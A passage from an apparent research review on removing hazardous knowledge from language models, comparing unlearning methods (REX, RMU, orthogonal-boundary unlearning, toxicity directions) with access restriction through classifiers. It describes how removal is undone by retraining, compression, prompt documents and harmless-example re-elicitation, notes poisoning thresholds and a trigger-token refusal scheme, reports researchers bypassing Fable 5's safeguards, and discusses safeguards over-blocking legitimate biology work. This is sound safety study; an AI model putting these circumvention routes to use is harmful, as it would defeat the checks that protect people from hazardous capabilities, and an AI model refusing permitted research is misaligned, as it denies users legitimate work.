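However, larger models may need more accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, the filter would have to miss a smaller share of them as the training text grows. Roland and colleagues labelled all the text accurately in their experiments across model sizes, so their results don't settle this. They also trained the two largest sizes only once, measured only the models' loss, and did not test how later training,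 such as training to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

Training a large model from scratch just to make a subject removable is also expensive. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) avoids this by adding small trainable modules to finished models with up to 32 billion weights. However, it targets behaviour that a model picks up during further training, whereas hazardous knowledge is usually already in the finished model.

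*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method meant to move a model's existing hazardous knowledge into parts that can be deleted. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on general text, and trains the router to send each kind of text to the matching group. After that, it deletes the copies. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the originals, so REX ends with a light round of RMU.

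In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion weights, deleting the copies lowered the score on hazardous biology by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. Such a small change in MMLU could still hide a large loss in virology, as it did with RMU.

The removal also held up much better than RMU's after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training. The hazardous biology score rose from 32% to 43% with REX and from 44% to 78% with RMU. But Jin and colleagues' procedure puts the deleted experts back for this training, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge before they are removed again for release. That would help a developer who wants to keep improving a model, but someone who downloaded the public version and retrained it would not have those experts, so the knowledge might return faster.

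## Is narrow removal of a dangerous capability intrinsically hard?

Reuse and degeneracy suggest an argument that removing a dangerous capability must always do a lot of harm:

1. The capability depends on components that benign functions also use.
2. Disabling a component harms every function that uses it.
3. The capability has several routes, each sufficient on its own.
4. To remove the capability, a developer must therefore disable every route.
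5. The routes serve different benign functions, so the harm adds up.

Suppose a model can answer a hazardous question in three ways: by recalling the answer, working it out from general chemistry, or finding it in a document in the prompt. The model also uses recall to teach virology, chemistry to design drugs, and document reading to summarise research. Disabling recall lowers its score on a virology test by 30 points, but it can still answer the hazardous question in the other two ways. Disabling chemistry as well lowers its drug design score by 20 points, but it can still find the answer in the prompt. The capability disappears only when the developer also disables document reading, which lowers the model's summarisation score by 40 points.

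### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1 has good support in ordinary models. For example, Sondej and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also used its strongest hazardous-biology directions heavily when processing harmless biology text.

Premise 2 is too strong, because a developer doesn't have to disable a whole component. In the linear model, a clean push can change the target without affecting other functions that use the same components. Benign functions can also have backups. If a language model could teach virology by two routes, losing one might barely affect its teaching.

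The evidence for premise 3 comes mostly from simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Even in those tasks, some of the apparent backup was components suppressing the right answer less than usual. Hazardous knowledge often returns after unlearning, but leftover traces of it could explain this even if the model has no second route to that knowledge.

Step 4 doesn't follow if the three routes converge. If they all passed their results through one component that did nothing else, disabling it would be enough. Such a bottleneck may not exist inside a model, since the last layers help to produce every answer. But a developer can build one outside the model by having a second system check each request and answer.

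The sum in step 5 can be too high or too low. It is too high if two routes serve the same benign function, since disabling both may do little more harm than disabling one. It is too low if each route is a backup for the other, since disabling one alone does no harm but disabling both destroys the function. Developers can also retrain a damaged model to recover some of what it lost, but this risks bringing back the dangerous capability.

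So the argument describes one way that removing a dangerous capability could seriously damage other capabilities, but it doesn't establish that this must happen. Whether it does depends largely on why the functions overlap.

### Overlap from training and overlap in the task

Two functions may share components only because of how a particular model learned them. A model trained differently could perform both functions with less sharing. SGTM produces such models by reserving weights for one subject.

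Task-made overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Anyone who can do one, including a human expert, already has much of what the other requires. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Vaccine research requires knowledge about pathogens however a model is trained.

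Narrow removal can still be possible when a dangerous task and a useful one require much of the same knowledge. Suppose the dangerous task requires four pieces of knowledge, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and vaccine research requires {1, 2, 3}. Removing piece 4 stops the dangerous task and leaves vaccine research intact. But if diagnosing patients requires {3, 4}, removing any piece harms vaccine research, diagnosis or both. Narrow removal is impossible in principle only if every piece the dangerous task requires is also required by at least one useful task.

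Knowledge doesn't really divide into numbered pieces, but the example shows what a claim of impossibility would have to establish. Vaccines and captopril are evidence only that dangerous and benign knowledge overlap, which is a weaker claim. Anthropic's safeguards distinguish "clearly harmful" content from dual-use content, which suggests that some dangerous knowledge has little benign use.

Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves can be called intrinsic to those tasks, because it would also exist in a human expert or in a computer program with a completely different design. The word fits poorly when the overlap comes from training, since another training run could change it. Superposition is a harder case because it makes some features overlap regardless of training, but training affects which ones, so a developer may be able to keep a few dangerous features apart from the rest.

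### Is entanglement a property of transformers?

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, calls dual-use entanglement "an intrinsic geometric property of transformer representations". The paper attributes it to the vocabulary that harmful and harmless work in the same field share, the similar representations of both in the early and middle layers, and superposition, which makes different concepts share neurons. Ronchetti cites earlier work for parts of this explanation but doesn't test whether the entanglement is intrinsic.

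The experiments instead test a way to limit the damage. They use questions from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. Ronchetti ran models on the harmless questions, recorded the activations entering certain weight matrices, and found the directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared length. Unlearning could then change a matrix's output only through the remaining directions:

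new output = *Wh* + Δ*W* *Ph*

Here *h* is an activation, Δ*W* is the change unlearning makes, and *P* removes the protected directions. As in AlphaEdit, an activation that lies entirely in the protected directions gives the same output as before.

In the layers Ronchetti chose, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. If anything, this counts against the idea that entanglement leaves no room for a clean change. But free dimensions help only if hazardous activations extend into them, which the 8% figure doesn't measure. If the part of a hazardous activation within the protected directions is 99% as long as the whole activation, the part that unlearning can act on is only 14% as long. The 8% figure also depends on how many harmless questions the researcher includes. In a related measurement, the protected share rose from 4% of dimensions with 10 questions to 27%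 with 500.

The table shows what happened when Ronchetti trained four models to forget hazardous computer security under this constraint.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Hazardous computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 31% → 23% | 41% → 41% | 57% → 56% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23% → 4% | 49% → 48% | 74% → 73% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 99% → 100% | 43% → 42% | 58% → 58% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78% → 67% | 38% → 28% | 52% → 32% |

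Qwen refused far more harmful requests but kept nearly all of its hazardous knowledge. SmolLM almost never refused anything before or after the intervention. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost twice as many points on MMLU, where its score fell by 20 points. The paper also reports near-perfect accuracy on harmless questions, but it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as correct. Granite scored over 99% on that measure despite its loss on MMLU.

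In Ronchetti's other settings, the general knowledge score also fell whenever the hazardous score dropped substantially. Entanglement could explain this, but so could the method, which protected directions found with questions about dual-use concepts, while MMLU covers many other subjects. RMU greatly lowered Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous computer security with hardly any loss on MMLU, so the two scores don't have to fall together in a transformer.

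More fundamentally, all four models were trained in the ordinary way, and testing whether entanglement is intrinsic to transformers requires comparing transformers trained in different ways. When Wybitul and colleagues did this, the same text produced very different degrees of separation depending on how the model was trained, which suggests that much of the entanglement in ordinary models comes from how they are trained.

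### Facts, subjects, skills and tendencies

A single fact is usually the easiest target. Ronchetti notes that standard unlearning methods work well when the target is isolated from general capabilities, as with the biographies of invented authors that researchers often use as a test. The details about invented people in LACUNA are isolated in the same way. A real fact is connected to more of what the model knows, but a developer who removes it still has a limited set of related facts to check.

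Removing all of a model's knowledge of a field such as hazardous virology is likely to damage its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because the field includes general concepts as well as specific facts. But a developer might not have to remove all of it. If a dangerous project requires every one of several specialised steps, removing knowledge of one step could be enough, as long as the user can't get it elsewhere. Tests such as WMDP measure average knowledge of a field, so they may not detect whether a model has lost knowledge of that step.

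A general skill is probably the hardest capability to remove narrowly. Defenders and attackers both need to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it, so they share part of the task, and there may be no separate fact to remove. Removing such a skill could be like disabling addition in the processor that Jonas and Kording studied, which would stop many programs besides the target. The standard benchmarks provide little evidence about skills because they cover invented profiles and hazardous knowledge.

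A tendency, such as writing abusive text, may require a different method altogether. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried to remove toxicity with a variant of RMU that they had designed for dangerous knowledge. It reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to find the direction that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and used the forget loss

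forget loss = Σ (*h*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ)²,

where *h*ᵢ is the activation on the last token of a toxic text at layer *i* and *d*ᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to the toxicity direction for its layer. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

One reason may be that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the directions at two layers was usually below 0.5. If the cosine between a signal and the removed direction is 0.5, 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the signal remains. Changing one or two layers had little effect in that model, while changing groups of three or more worked better on average.

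The toxicity and knowledge methods use different directions as well as different numbers of layers, so comparing them doesn't establish which difference mattered. The knowledge method was also unreliable across models. It gave the best trade-off between forgetting and general knowledge in three models, but its combined score in Llama-3.1-8B was zero, which suggests that general knowledge had fallen to about chance. Atil and colleagues used MMLU to measure the side effects of removing toxicity, but that benchmark wouldn't reveal whether a model had become worse at recognising abuse, a skill that moderators need.

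This result is still a reason to be cautious about calling the difficulty intrinsic, because when a method fails to remove something cleanly, the developer may have chosen the wrong objective for that kind of target.

### Rebuilding a missing capability

Even perfect removal may not last if the model can infer the missing knowledge. Nishi and colleagues' small transformer could infer some facts it had never seen, and current models can do much more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in black hole physics, so they can reach conclusions that were not in their training text.

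How much removed knowledge a model could rebuild probably depends on the subject. A mathematical result follows from premises the model may already have, and reading the code is enough to find many software flaws. But general principles often aren't enough to predict how a particular organism behaves, so scientists have to find out by experiment. A model that had lost an experimental result might be able to suggest possibilities without knowing which was right.

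In Shilov and colleagues' filtering experiment, a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment made the model hardly any worse at biology than a weak filter did. This is slight evidence that neighbouring subjects teach a model little biology. However, the model was small, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, which is a poor test of multi-step reasoning.

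Putting documents in the prompt restores missing knowledge more directly, and it worked even on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A developer could prevent this by making the model worse at learning from documents, but that would ruin it for most purposes. A model with internet access may also find the documents itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 82% on WANDR, a test of searching for information. Removing knowledge from the weights therefore protects best when the knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere.

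Rebuilding is different from re-elicitation, in which a prompt brings out knowledge that the model never lost. Ronchetti tested re-elicitation by placing a harmless question and answer before each harmful request. This raised compliance from 18% to 37% in the original Qwen3.5-4B, and from 1.5% to 16% after unlearning. Because the examples were harmless, they are unlikely to have supplied the hazardous knowledge. More thorough removal could prevent re-elicitation but not rebuilding.

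Ronchetti trained a version of Qwen without protecting any directions, and it complied less than 1% of the time after the same examples. Ronchetti attributes this to damage that unlearning did to the model's ability to process the examples. If so, the model resisted this attack because it had lost a useful skill.

### Restricting access instead

*ConceptGuard* proposes preventing harmful uses of dual-use concepts instead of removing the concepts from the model. Developers can also pursue this goal without changing what the model knows, by controlling who can use the model and for what purposes.

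Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are an example. Both are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and computer security. Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available to organisations working in those fields that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting.

Anthropic says that for Fable 5, an earlier version, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests and answers in restricted areas of biology. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model handles the request. The argument from reuse and degeneracy leaves out this external bottleneck. A classifier that examines the answer can block it whether the model recalled it, worked it out or found it in a document, so the developer doesn't have to disable each way of producing it.

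The underlying model also keeps its abilities in other subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference is small, but the test may include few tasks in restricted areas.

In those areas, the side effects can be much larger. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the safeguards together took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists would have encountered them far more often. An August update reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much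 of their research. OpenAI has a similar programme for vetted institutions, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Virology is also the subject that RMU damaged most. Restricting access doesn't eliminate overlap created by the task itself, because the classifier still has to sort requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. But a developer can correct the classifier's errors by updating it, and can give vetted virologists the full model. Unlearning leaves the same gaps in the altered model for everyone who uses it.

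Keeping the knowledge may even make refusals more accurate. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models on text in which a special token marked the hazardous sentences, then taught them to refuse hazardous questions unless the token was present. Without the token, the models scored about 18% on hazardous questions and kept 93% of their original MMLU performance. Models that knew more about the hazardous subject refused more selectively. This makes sense, because it is hard to distinguish a dangerous question from a similar harmless one without understanding both. The obvious weakness is that anyone who could insert the token might get hazardous answers.

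All such safeguards work only if nobody finds a way around them. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in 2026 and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality, so it temporarily cut off every user. It later trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November to let its safeguards catch up.

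Restricting access also requires the developer to keep control of the weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers, and a developer who publishes them can no longer restrict access. Removal still offers some protection in these cases, but its durability varies. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses a model to four bits per weight, a common way to run it on cheaper hardware. Rounding is a likely reason. If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, the compressed weight is 0.5 with or without unlearning.

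| | Removing the capability | Restricting access |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the side effects | Everyone who uses the altered model | Mainly users without special access |
| How people get round it | Retraining, compression, documents in the prompt | Prompts that evade the classifier, false claims during vetting |
| Effect of publishing or stealing the weights | Some protection may remain | The protection disappears |
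| Work after release | Little, unless someone finds a way to restore the capability | Constant monitoring, vetting and updates |

A developer who keeps control of the weights can both remove knowledge that has little benign use and restrict access to dual-use knowledge. Someone who publishes the weights has to make one decision for all users about which dual-use knowledge to remove.
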